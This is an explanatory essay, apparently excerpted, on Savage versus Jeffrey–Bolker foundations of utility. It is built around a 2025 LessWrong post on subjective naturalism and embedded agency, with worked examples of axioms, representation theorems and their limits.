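# Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and colleagues on Jeffrey–Bolker versus Savage foundations of utility

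## The question, the authors and their two tests

Decision theory is the formal study of choice under uncertainty. It usually assigns each thing that might happen a probability and a utility, which is a number for how good it would be. Decision theorists disagree about what kinds of objects these numbers should be assigned to. The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), assigned probabilities to states of the world and utilities to consequences. His agent chooses among acts, each of which fixes a consequence for every state. Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and Ethan Bolker, who supplied the axioms soon after, had the agent believe, value and rank only propositions, meaning anything that can be true or false. An act such as "I will take the umbrella" is a proposition, just like "it will rain".

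On 4 February 2025, Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein published *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a short post on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI. They argued that an agent who is part of the world she reasons about fits badly into Savage's framework and much better into Jeffrey and Bolker's. They judged the frameworks by two tests, richness and austerity.

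### From preferences to probabilities and utilities

A preference is a ranking in which the agent likes one thing at least as much as another. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Choices reveal preferences, but credences can't be observed directly, so decision theorists have looked for ways to recover credences and utilities from preferences. They use representation theorems, which prove that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described by a probability function and a utility function, so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. The agent need not calculate this average or have any numbers in mind. Such a proof also doesn't settle whether preferences are more basic than beliefs and desires,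 since one can equally start with the probabilities and utilities and derive the preferences from them.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s. Their agent ranks gambles with stated odds. An agent who likes apples best might be indifferent between a pear for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of an apple and a 30 per cent chance of nothing. If the apple has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the pear has utility 0.7. Because the odds are given, only the utilities have to be derived.

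Savage and Bolker derive probabilities as well as utilities from an agent's preferences. An agent who prefers winning $100 if it rains to winning $100 if it stays dry, and has no other stake in the weather, thinks rain is more likely. Savage's axioms turn such comparisons into a full set of probabilities. Herrmann and colleagues count this as an advance on von Neumann and Morgenstern because Savage does not have to assume that the agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, or even that she has any. Bolker's theorem similarly derives probabilities from an agent's ranking of propositions.

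### Framework and decision rule

Herrmann and colleagues distinguish two things that people call "decision theory", frameworks and decision rules, and their post is about frameworks. A framework is a formal way to represent an agent's beliefs, desires and preferences. A decision rule, such as "maximise expected utility", is an instruction for choosing that is stated within a framework.

The distinction matters because many readers associate Jeffrey–Bolker with evidential decision theory, the rule Jeffrey first formulated in that framework. Under that rule, an agent should choose the available proposition with the highest desirability. Desirability, Jeffrey's utility for propositions, is the probability-weighted average value of the ways a proposition could be true. Under causal decision theory, the main rival, she should weigh only what the act would bring about.

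A stock example shows how both rules apply to the same attitudes. Suppose a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. The agent values smoking at 10 and cancer at −100. Her credence in cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. Her credence that she will smoke is 0.5, so her overall credence in cancer is also 0.5.

- By the evidential rule, smoking scores 10 − 80 = −70 and abstaining scores −20, so she should abstain.
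- By the causal rule, smoking leaves the chance of cancer where it was, at 0.5. Smoking scores 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining −50, so she should smoke.

Both calculations use the same credences and values. The causal rule adds an operation that works out what the probabilities would be if the agent intervened to make an act true. A causal decision theorist can add that operation to a Jeffrey–Bolker model without giving anything up, so accepting the framework does not commit anyone to the evidential rule. But the evidential rule requires only a list of the available acts and what is already in the model, whereas the causal rule requires causal information from elsewhere. Jeffrey thought the chief virtue of his theory was that it made no use of causal notions.

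### From Demski's argument to the 2025 post

The post belongs to a line of work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) surveyed the obstacles such agents face in *Embedded Agency*. The traditional agent acts on her environment from outside, knows how her actions lead to results, can model the environment in every detail, and never has to think about how she herself works. An embedded agent has none of these advantages. Her model of the world has to fit inside the world, and she is a physical system whose parts can change or work against each other.

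A year later, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) used Jeffrey–Bolker to explain what it means for a rational agent to have preferences. He argued against a view he called reductive utility. On this view, a "world" is a complete physical configuration of the universe, preferences come from a function that assigns a number to each world, and some computer program could calculate that number to any desired accuracy.

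Requiring that a program can compute the utility function excludes some preferences that look simple. In Demski's example, pressing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A world can be written as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and 0 on every other day. A program that reads the string can stop when it finds a 1. While it has read only zeros, it cannot stop, because the press may still come. No program computes this utility function, so a defender of reductive utility has to say that nobody could have this preference.

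Demski proposed to start from the agent instead. Her beliefs are about events she can think of, and tables and chairs are as good a subject as quarks. Utility attaches to these events directly. The main constraint is that when an event splits into exclusive parts, its utility must be the probability-weighted average of theirs. Complete worlds need not come into it. To decide about the button, the agent needs only a credence that she will ever press it, which she revises as the days go by. Say she starts with credence 1/2 that she never will, 1/4 that she will on day one, 1/8 on day two, and so on. Her expected utility is then 0. After three days without a press, her credence that she ever will has dropped to 1/9 and her expected utility to about −7.8. Each step is easy arithmetic, although the function on whole worlds is uncomputable. (Such an agent would of course press the button at once.)

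A reviewer on LessWrong found the framework interesting but the case for it weak, objecting that Demski had assumed a convenient set of credences. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random, and that the agent presses the button on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. This set-up is easy to simulate, but the probability that the button ever gets pressed is now the probability that a random program halts. That number is known as Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it to arbitrary accuracy. So moving utility from worlds to events only sometimes avoids the difficulty. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable preferences, and thought that Jeffrey–Bolker only hints at how an agent should carry her values over when her picture of physics changes. A full answer would have to specify the language of the propositions and how their desirabilities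 respond to evidence.

Demski later granted that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration. He had wanted to make three separate points: that one can define beliefs on events without worlds, that one can define utility the same way, and that uncomputable utilities then look less strange. The reviewer's example weakens the third point but not the first two, which are the ones that carry over to the comparison with Savage. Savage's states are full descriptions of everything outside the agent's control.

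Herrmann came to the subject through a different question, which Anna Salamon (2024) raised at the end of December 2024 in *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* She asked whether any sufficiently smart mind, human or artificial, must become a VNM agent, named after von Neumann and Morgenstern, which has a fixed utility function and always picks whatever gets it the most expected utility. She guessed that other simple patterns might be stable too, and gave an economy as a possible example. A trader who cares about some event spends money preparing for it, and so has less influence if the event does not happen. The economy's preferences in one eventuality therefore depend on the chance of another, which violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

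In a reply on 31 December, Herrmann pointed out two ways to look for alternatives. One is to keep the mathematical setting of gambles and outcomes and vary the pattern of preference, as the economy example does. The other is to change the setting, and here he recommended Jeffrey–Bolker for two reasons. First, the agent in Jeffrey–Bolker ranks only propositions she thinks possible. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent must rank every probability distribution over consequences, and Savage's agent must rank every function from states to consequences, including scenarios that make no causal sense to her. Second, Jeffrey–Bolker drops the requirement in Savage-style theories that the agent's acts have no influence on the state of the world.

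This answers only part of what Salamon asked. Herrmann himself said that Bolker's theorem also represents rational preferences as maximising expected utility. A Jeffrey–Bolker agent with fixed desirabilities and a maximising rule would be a VNM agent by Salamon's definition, which does not mention gambles. Herrmann offered a different account of what such an agent has preferences about.

For more detail, Herrmann referred readers to the first chapter of his thesis, which sets out his approach to embedded agency and why he finds Jeffrey–Bolker attractive, and to a write-up comparing Jeffrey–Bolker with Savage that he had made "with Gerard", whose surname he did not give. The post followed five weeks later, and Herrmann told a commenter that his reply to Salamon had partly motivated it. Its byline lists only Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, so the write-up with Gerard is a separate text. According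 to his LessWrong profile, Herrmann was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Groningen at about this time. He has since become an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill.

Mohseni later applied the framework in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025), which studies agents who are unsure of their own values. In its example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and dividing it looks like a clear loss to each. On reflection, they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. "Divide the orange, seeds to the arborist" is a more specific proposition than "divide the orange", so a Jeffrey–Bolker model already assigns it its own credence and utility. The paper proves that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values in this way has positive expected utility. This shows that the framework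 is convenient, but it is weaker evidence that the framework is necessary, because London and Mohseni suspect that similar results hold in Savage's framework and in von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

### Richness and austerity

Herrmann and colleagues call their view subjective naturalism, a term they take from Herrmann. It is naturalist because it treats the agent as a physical system subject to the same laws as everything else. It is subjective because they judge a model by how well it fits the agent's own picture of the world, whether or not that picture is accurate. A framework should represent everything in that picture and nothing beyond it, and each requirement gives a test.

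**Richness** requires the model to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about herself. If she can think "I will pick up the pen" or "tomorrow I will be 90 per cent sure of rain", the model must give her credences in those propositions and, where appropriate, desirabilities for them. When a commenter asked about "meaningfully consider", Herrmann said it means something like being part of the agent's theory of the world.

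**Austerity** requires that the model include only what the agent thinks possible. If she is certain that something cannot happen, she should not have to rank it.

A model could easily pass the richness test alone by including every describable scenario, or the austerity test alone by including almost nothing. The authors argue that Savage's framework fails both. Its agent has no credences about her own acts, and the rectangular field assumption requires her to rank every function from states to consequences, even those she finds absurd. The authors argue that Jeffrey–Bolker passes both tests.

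They present the tests as one way of making "certain requirements of embedded agency" precise, but the tests don't cover every requirement. Richness directly addresses the problem of an agent who has to reason about herself. Neither test addresses the problem that her model must fit inside the world it describes. Jeffrey–Bolker is no more realistic than Savage on this point, since the standard version assumes that she can split every proposition into finer ones without end. The authors claim to offer only "a useful starting point" and explicitly say that the framework does not solve all the problems of embedded agency.

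Herrmann thinks one thing missing from the bare Jeffrey–Bolker framework is the agent's sense of control. Her credence that she will pick up the pen is the same kind of thing as her credence that it will rain, and nothing in the framework shows that only picking up the pen is up to her. London and Mohseni add a list of the propositions that count as acts. That is enough for their theorem, but it assumes the agent's view of what she controls, and Herrmann wants an account of how she comes to have it.

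## Savage's framework: the charges and the defence

Savage's agent has credences about states, utilities for consequences and preferences among acts. An act is a function that assigns one consequence to every state.

### The umbrella example

Suppose she is going out and can take an umbrella or leave it. The states are rain, with probability 0.3, and dry weather. The consequences are getting wet (worth 0), staying dry but carrying an umbrella (worth 6), and staying dry with her hands free (worth 10). Taking the umbrella gives her 6 in either state, so it scores 6. Leaving it scores 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she should leave it.

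In general, Savage's agent likes act *f* at least as much as act *g* exactly when

Σ P(*s*) u(*f*(*s*)) ≥ Σ P(*s*) u(*g*(*s*)),

where each sum runs over the states *s*, P is her probability and u is her utility.

With two states and three consequences, there are 3 × 3 = 9 functions from states to consequences. Only two are available to her, but under the rectangular field assumption she must rank all nine.

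| If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected utility | Available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| hands free | hands free | 10 | no |
| carrying | hands free | 8.8 | no |
| hands free | carrying | 7.2 | no |
| wet | hands free | 7 | yes: leave it |
| carrying | carrying | 6 | yes: take it |
| wet | carrying | 4.2 | no |
| hands free | wet | 3 | no |
| carrying | wet | 1.8 | no |
| wet | wet | 0 | no |

The act worth 3 is absurd because she would have to stay dry in the rain without an umbrella and get soaked in fine weather. The act worth 8.8 is less strange, since she could achieve it with a perfect forecast.

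### The axioms and the theorem

Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from her ranking of acts. It rests on seven axioms, of which the most debated is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequence in some states, those states should not affect which act she prefers. Suppose two acts both leave her hands free in dry weather, but when it rains, one leaves her carrying an umbrella and the other leaves her wet. If she would rather carry an umbrella than get wet when it rains, she must prefer the first act. She must still prefer it if both acts are changed to leave her carrying the umbrella, or wet, in dry weather. In the table, the difference in expected utility is 1.8 in all three cases: 8.8 against 7, 6 against 4.2, and 1.8 against 0.

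The other axioms require her ranking to cover every pair of acts and contain no cycles. Her ranking of two consequences must not depend on the state, and her view of which of two events is the better bet must not depend on the prize. She must prefer at least one act to another. Whenever she strictly prefers one act to another, she must be able to divide the states so finely that changing either act's result in any one part would not reverse the preference. The seventh axiom matters only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

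*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) states the result compactly. An agent satisfies the axioms exactly when there is a unique probability measure over states, and a bounded utility function over consequences, such that she ranks acts by expected utility. "Bounded" means that utilities have an upper and a lower limit, though their zero point and unit are arbitrary. The probability measure is finitely additive, meaning that for any finite number of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Savage did not require this for infinitely many events.

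The umbrella table has too few states for the theorem, because the axiom about fine divisions requires infinitely many. One could add them by including an infinite sequence of coin tosses in the description of the weather.

### Why the proof needs impossible acts

Her choice between the two available acts isn't enough to separate what she believes from what she wants. She prefers leaving the umbrella, but she would also prefer this if the chance of rain were 0.1 and carrying it were worth 8, since leaving it would then score 9.

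Savage separates them with bets, like the bet of $100 on rain. The absurd act is a bet on rain that gives her free hands if it rains and a soaking if it stays dry. Leaving the umbrella gives her free hands if it stays dry and a soaking if it rains, so if she prefers it to the absurd act, she must think dry weather more likely. To measure her credence in rain, we can add a draw from ten equally likely tickets. If she is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning it if one of three named tickets is drawn, her credence in rain is 0.3.

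Savage then derives utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, by comparing sure things with gambles. His sure things are constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. For example, if staying dry with free hands is worth 10 and getting wet is worth 0, then carrying an umbrella whatever the weather is worth 6 to an agent who is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of staying dry with free hands and a 0.4 chance of getting wet. Savage's proof requires a constant act for every consequence, although he never listed this among his axioms.

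Taking the umbrella is a constant act that she can perform, but most constant acts can't be performed. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, give the example of a traveller who chooses to fly and finds the flight cancelled. "Arrived by plane" is a possible consequence only if the flight leaves, yet the constant act must produce it even if the flight is cancelled. They find the same problem in Savage's own example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The constant act for "six-egg omelette" must produce a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. The cook can imagine such an act, but he also has to rank it alongside the acts he could really perform.

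### The two charges

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* argues that Savage's framework fails the requirement of richness, which is that the model include everything the agent can consider, because Savage's agent has no credences about her own acts. Her credences are about sets of states, and "I will take the umbrella" is not a set of states. The framework therefore cannot represent her credence that she will take it, even if she knows that she usually forgets.

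Austerity excludes whatever the agent thinks impossible, and the charge based on it is that Savage's framework requires her to rank acts she thinks nobody could perform. The post's examples are an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't, and an act that makes a nuclear attack depend on a coin toss. Bolker thought it "unreasonable to ask a decision maker to express preferences" about things he believes can't happen. He called this the Bolker objection and added that it could equally be named after Jeffrey. Jeffrey listed "the notion of a gamble" among the causal notions he was glad to do without.

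Gambles are causal because they make a prize depend on an event. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin toss can't affect the weather, so the agent has to imagine a world with different causal relations from those she believes in. A critic who rejects such gambles can still accept ordinary hypothetical choices. Gaifman and Liu, for instance, do not object to invented but realistic scenarios.

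Herrmann made the related complaint, in his comment on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, that Savage's agent can't think that her acts influence the state. In an example from a seminar by the philosopher Konek, protection costs 10 and damage to the agent's property would cost 400. If the states are "damage" and "no damage", refusing to pay is better by 10 in both, so she should refuse. This is bad advice if the man selling protection is also the one who does the damage. Savage answered that the problem is ill-posed, because the probabilities of the states must not depend on the act.

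One can usually repair such a problem by choosing different states. *A Note on States and Acts* describes a standard method, in which each state specifies what every available act would lead to. One state is then "damage only if I refuse", and another is "no damage either way". If her credences in these are 0.8 and 0.2, paying costs 10 and refusing costs 320 on average, so she should pay. But this repair makes the ranking much longer. With two available acts and three consequences, the umbrella problem would have 3² = 9 states instead of two, and therefore 3⁹ = 19,683 functions to rank instead of nine.

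### Putting the agent into the states

A commenter on the post replied that Savage's framework can satisfy richness if its terms are read broadly. On this reading, a state is anything that, combined with an act, produces a consequence. It need not be a state of the external world, and an act need not be a discrete external action. The states could then include the agent's memory, her habits and what she will do next week, and she would have credences about all of these.

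This answers much of the richness charge, but her present choice remains a problem. If one state includes the fact that she takes the umbrella, leaving it must still have a consequence in that state, because an act is a function on all the states. She would then have to evaluate leaving the umbrella in a situation where she takes it. Including her present choice in the states therefore gives her more impossible acts to rank. It also violates act–state independence, because by choosing she settles which state is actual.

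A defender could instead deny that an agent should have credences about her present choice. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that probabilities for one's own acts have no sensible interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cites James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who argue against him that such probabilities are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them. If Levi is right, Savage's framework is right to omit these credences, but his argument does not address the objection about impossible acts.

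### Small worlds

Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world, meaning a situation simple enough for the agent to think through every contingency beforehand. Savage summed up his approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposing approach with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", in a passage his son quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020).

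Binmore explains the restriction by the purpose of the axioms. They require an agent's judgements to be consistent with one another, but not to be accurate. The agent starts with gut feelings about many hypothetical choices, finds the conflicts, and revises her judgements until none remain. Savage did this when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that his answers about hypothetical gambles broke his own axioms. On this view, the agent uses hypothetical acts to test her judgements. She can use the absurd umbrella act to check whether her views about rain fit with her other views, without believing that anyone could perform it.

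This is a good answer to the austerity charge when the agent has a short list of states and wants to check her reasoning. But a small world can still contain impossible acts, as the umbrella and omelette examples show. The restriction also excludes the case that interests Herrmann and colleagues, in which an agent reasons about a world that includes her. They agree that Savage's theory is very useful for some purposes, so the two sides are closer on its proper scope than the word "charge" suggests.

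Small worlds also leave some uncertainty inside the consequences. One of Savage's examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome objects that the swimmer might get cramp and drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely she thinks that is. Similarly, the utility of 6 for carrying an umbrella already reflects the agent's credence that she will leave it on the bus. This does no harm in a quick decision, but it makes a small-world model incomplete as an account of what beliefs and values are, because some of the agent's beliefs are hidden in numbers that are supposed to represent only her values.

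Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, takes a more modest view of the method. He regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which may or may not be a good one, between the agent's problem and a gambler's in a pure game of chance. On this view, impossible acts are no more troubling than other imaginary bets, but Savage's theorem no longer shows how every rational agent must rank her options.

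### Weaker assumptions

Gaifman and Liu keep Savage's basic design but drop some of its unrealistic assumptions. Their main change is to require only two constant acts, one of which the agent prefers to the other, instead of a constant act for every consequence.

The umbrella example shows how this helps. Taking the umbrella is one constant act, and jumping into a pond can be the other, since it leaves her wet in any weather. To find the utility of being dry with her hands free, we can hold a draw with seven equally likely tickets before she sets out. She leaves the umbrella at home, and jumps into the pond if ticket seven comes up. She ends up dry with her hands free with probability 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6, and wet otherwise. If she is indifferent between this plan and taking the umbrella, which is worth 6, then being dry with her hands free is worth 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10. She never has to imagine staying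 dry in the rain without an umbrella, and the three functions in the table that involve this are no longer needed.

Six functions remain, and she still can't carry out the one in which she takes the umbrella if it is going to rain and leaves it if it isn't. Gaifman and Liu keep Savage's assumption that she can cut and paste acts, so that for any two acts and any event there is a third act that matches the first if the event happens and the second if it doesn't. This assumption is harmless when the event is a coin toss that she sees before choosing, but not when she learns whether it will rain only once she is outside.

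Gaifman and Liu also prove that the theorem needs far fewer events than Savage assumed. Savage's proof requires the collection of events to be closed under infinite combinations, which makes it at least as large as the set of real numbers. Gaifman and Liu use a countable collection, one that could be written out as an endless list, but they assign expected utilities only to acts with finitely many possible consequences. This restriction seems minor, and they argue that these acts cover every decision a realistic theory has to handle.

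These changes answer a large part of the austerity charge. The two remaining constant acts are still demanding in a larger world, because each must be worth the same in every state. For example, a dry walk with an umbrella is not worth 6 in a state that includes nuclear war. Gaifman and Liu do not address the richness charge, since their acts are still functions and their states still exclude acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites work by Richard Bradley that drops the rectangular field assumption but requires more structure in the set of things the agent ranks.

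### Should a general agent rank everything?

Some theorists think that the agent should rank impossible acts. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) contains the common defence that adding hypothetical acts to the ranking is harmless because it need not change any preference she already has. This is true in the umbrella example, where many rankings of the nine functions put leaving the umbrella above taking it. But these rankings imply different probabilities and utilities. If she has no real opinion about the seven extra functions, whoever ranks them for her also chooses her probabilities and utilities.

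Shuo Li recently gave a more ambitious defence on LessWrong, in the discussion of *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*. Li argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should by definition be able to evaluate all acts. The argument is stronger if we add that any agent may be wrong about what is possible, and that an agent that has ranked everything already has a preference when a supposedly impossible option turns up. But generality seems to require only that an agent can evaluate a new option once it takes that option seriously, not that it has already ranked every function from states to consequences.

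The defence has another problem, which concerns strict dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one act to another if it is at least as good in every state and better throughout some event that matters to her preferences. Li credits Wakker, who proved in 1993 that Savage's axioms usually lead to violations of a related principle, strict stochastic dominance, and Stinchcombe, who in 1997 gave an example with countably infinitely many states in which an agent is indifferent between two acts even though one is better in every state. Li and Jingni Yang then proved that any ranking that satisfies Savage's axioms violates strict dominance somewhere if there are countably infinitely many states and every set of states counts as an event. For larger infinities, their proof needs an extra assumption from set theory.

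This can happen when a positive whole number is drawn with every number equally likely. If probability is only finitely additive, each number can have probability zero even though some number is certain to be drawn. One act gives utility 5 whatever the number, and another gives 5 + 1/*n* if the number is *n*, so the second is better in every state. The first thousand numbers together have probability zero, and for every later number the gain is less than a thousandth, so the expected gain is also less than a thousandth. The same reasoning with higher cut-offs puts the expected gain below any positive number, so it is zero and the agent is indifferent between the two acts.

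*Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference paper on the same problem, lists several ways to block the construction. These include countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinite lists of events, and limits on the acts, consequences or states. Li thinks the workable repairs require giving up Savage's ambition to cover everything, which was the reason for wanting an AGI to rank every act. Li does not conclude, however, that maximising expected utility is a mistake.

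## The Jeffrey–Bolker framework: what it gains and what it assumes

Jeffrey and Bolker's agent ranks the propositions in a Boolean algebra, which is a collection closed under "and", "or" and "not". "It rains", "I take the umbrella" and "I stay dry" all belong to the same algebra, although Savage would call them an event, an act and a consequence.

### Desirability

The framework uses two functions on this algebra. P is the agent's probability, and it is strictly positive, meaning that only the impossible proposition has probability zero. The other function, v, is a signed measure: it adds up over mutually exclusive propositions, as probability does, but it can be negative. Desirability is the quotient of the two:

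U(*A*) = v(*A*) / P(*A*).

Broome regards v as a convenient construction, the product of probability and utility. Dividing v(*A*) by P(*A*) turns a total into an average, so U(*A*) is the value the agent expects if *A* is true. The impossible proposition has no desirability, and the agent does not rank it.

In the umbrella case, suppose that the agent's credence in taking the umbrella is 0.5, independently of the rain.

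| | P | Worth | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| take it, rain | 0.15 | 6 | 0.9 |
| take it, dry weather | 0.35 | 6 | 2.1 |
| leave it, rain | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| leave it, dry weather | 0.35 | 10 | 3.5 |

Rain has desirability 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, and no rain has desirability 5.6 ÷ 0.7 = 8. "I stay dry" is true in every row except the third, so its desirability is 6.5 ÷ 0.85, or about 7.6. Taking the umbrella still has desirability 6, and leaving it still has desirability 7.

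Now suppose she becomes 90 per cent sure that she will take the umbrella. The desirability of rain rises from 3 to 5.4, and the desirability of no rain drops from 8 to 6.4. Her tastes and her forecast haven't changed, but rain is less bad news for someone who expects to have an umbrella. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework is richer than Savage's in this respect, because Savage's agent has no credence about her own act and his framework therefore can't represent this change in the usual way.

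The agent also doesn't have to find the right set of states first. In the protection example, if her credence in damage is 0.8 given that she refuses and 0 given that she pays, paying has the higher desirability even with the original states, "damage" and "no damage".

Conditional probabilities can also mislead an agent, because they record evidence as well as influence. Broome discusses two selfish twins who think alike and must each act nicely or nastily. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Acting nicely has the higher desirability because it is evidence that the other twin will do the same, yet each twin does better by acting nastily whatever the other does. Broome concludes that this is a weakness if desirability is meant to guide action, but not if it measures how good it would be for a proposition to be true,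 since a twin would be right to be pleased to learn that she was going to act nicely.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* argues that the agent can keep "if it rains, nuclear war" out of the algebra, but this gain in austerity needs qualification. If she thinks that rain with nuclear war and dry weather with an alien attack are each possible, the algebra must contain the proposition that one or the other happens, and she has to rank it. She still does not have to imagine an act that makes the war depend on the rain, and each disaster keeps the probability she actually gives it.

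### The axioms

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, set out conditions under which a ranking of propositions yields a probability function P and a utility function v. The ranking must compare every pair of propositions except those involving the impossible one, contain no cycles, and satisfy three further axioms.

**Averaging** is the condition that "*A* or *B*" ranks between *A* and *B* when the two exclude each other. If an agent would rather hear that a concert is on Friday than on Saturday, "Friday or Saturday" is worse news than Friday and better news than Saturday. If she is indifferent between the two days, "Friday or Saturday" is as good as either. As Broome points out, this is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which covers mixtures of prospects with any probabilities. In "*A* or *B*", *A* and *B*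 keep the relative probabilities that the agent already gives them.

**Impartiality** concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose *A* and *B* are mutually exclusive and both worth 4 to an agent. Take a third proposition, *C*, that is incompatible with both, has probability 0.2 and is worth 10. If *A* has probability 0.2, "*A* or *C*" is worth 7. If *B* has probability 0.4, "*B* or *C*" is worth 6, because *B*'s higher probability gives its lower value more weight in the average. If the agent is indifferent between "*A* or *C*" and "*B* or *C*", *A* and *B* must be equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever third proposition she uses, as long as it is not worth 4.

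**Continuity** rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. "It rains within *n* hours" comes closer to "it rains at some time" as *n* grows. If "it rains at some time" ranks strictly between two other propositions, then "it rains within *n* hours" must also rank between them once *n* is large enough.

Impartiality is the hardest axiom to defend, because the reason for trusting its test is the expected utility formula, which the axioms are supposed to establish. Broome thinks that Savage's axiom about bets and prizes has the same defect. In *The Logic of Decision*, the notes for a talk in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) compared impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". This is a notable concession, since Jeffrey was proud of having no gambles in his theory, although the agent still never has to imagine an impossible gamble.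 Bolker also explained that averaging alone allows a different measure at each level of the ranking, and that adding impartiality makes a single P and a single v sufficient for all levels.

Bolker's theorem also requires the algebra to be complete and atomless. A complete algebra contains the disjunction of any collection of its propositions, even an infinite one. In an atomless algebra, every proposition except the impossible one can be split into more specific ones, without end. The umbrella table illustrates the formula for desirability, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it has only four cells.

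### Why preferences do not fix the probabilities

Suppose *A* and not-*A* each have probability 0.5, with utilities 1 and −1. Now change the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25 and the utilities to 2/3 and −2. *A* is still best and not-*A* worst, and "*A* or not-*A*" is still worth 0, because 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.25 × 2. A ranking of three propositions could hardly settle anyone's credences, but Bolker proved that the same freedom remains in a complete, atomless algebra. Another pair P′ and v′ represents the same preferences exactly when

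P′ = *c*v + *d*P and v′ = *a*v + *b*P, so that U′ = (*a*U + *b*) / (*c*U + *d*),

where *ad* − *bc* is positive, *c*U + *d* is positive for every proposition she ranks, and the new probabilities add up to 1. If we give the necessarily true proposition utility 0 in both versions, then *b* = 0 and *d* = 1, but *c* can still vary. The example uses *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.5.

Suppose we subtract 6.5 from every utility in the umbrella case, so that the necessarily true proposition has utility 0, and then apply the transformation with *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.1. The agent's ranking stays the same, but her credence in rain drops from 0.3 to 0.195. Rain is also no longer independent of her act, since its probability is now 0.3 if she takes the umbrella and 0.1 if she leaves it.

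- The evidential rule recommends leaving the umbrella in both versions, because it simply follows the ranking.
- The causal rule, which uses her overall credence in rain, scores leaving at 0.5 and taking at −0.5 in the original version. In the transformed version it scores leaving at about −1.53 and taking at about −0.53, so she should take the umbrella.

A causal decision theorist who works in this framework therefore needs some way to fix the probabilities before applying the rule.

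In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), Richard Bradley uses an enriched version of Jeffrey–Bolker to assess the whole field of decision theory. He recovers Savage's expected utility by weighting the value of each result by the probability of its state and summing. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, object that such sums can change when P and U are replaced by another pair that fits the same preferences.

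In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, an agent's preferences may not determine a unique set of probabilities. Bolker and Jeffrey explained this by the smaller set of preferences they use. Savage can determine the probabilities because his agent also ranks gambles that she thinks impossible.

One remedy is to require utility to have no upper or lower limit. Any *c* other than zero would then make some probability negative, so P is unique, and utility is fixed apart from its zero and unit. Savage's theorem rules out unlimited utilities, because one could combine ever better prizes into a gamble with infinite expected utility. Jeffrey–Bolker can allow them, because the agent cannot freely assign probabilities to prizes. But preferences without limits are hard to describe. Broome finds Jeffrey's own condition for them "intuitively opaque", and Mongin and Baccelli call the requirement artificial.

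James Joyce's remedy is to take comparative belief as basic. The agent ranks propositions by how likely she thinks they are as well as by how much she wants them to be true, and a further axiom links the two rankings. This gives the same uniqueness as Savage's theorem, but the agent's beliefs no longer come from her preferences alone. Mongin and Baccelli regard this as a departure from the main tradition of decision theory. It should trouble subjective naturalists less, since they start from the agent's picture of the world, which already includes her beliefs.

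Herrmann mentioned both remedies in the comments on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, where he described the non-uniqueness as built-in imprecision. This imprecision differs from ordinary vagueness about the weather because each candidate probability function is paired with its own utilities.

### Does Jeffrey need Bolker's theorem?

A commenter on the post proposed to do without the theorem and start from Jeffrey's desirability axiom. If *X* and *Y* exclude each other and at least one has positive probability, then

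U(*X* or *Y*) = [P(*X*)U(*X*) + P(*Y*)U(*Y*)] / [P(*X*) + P(*Y*)].

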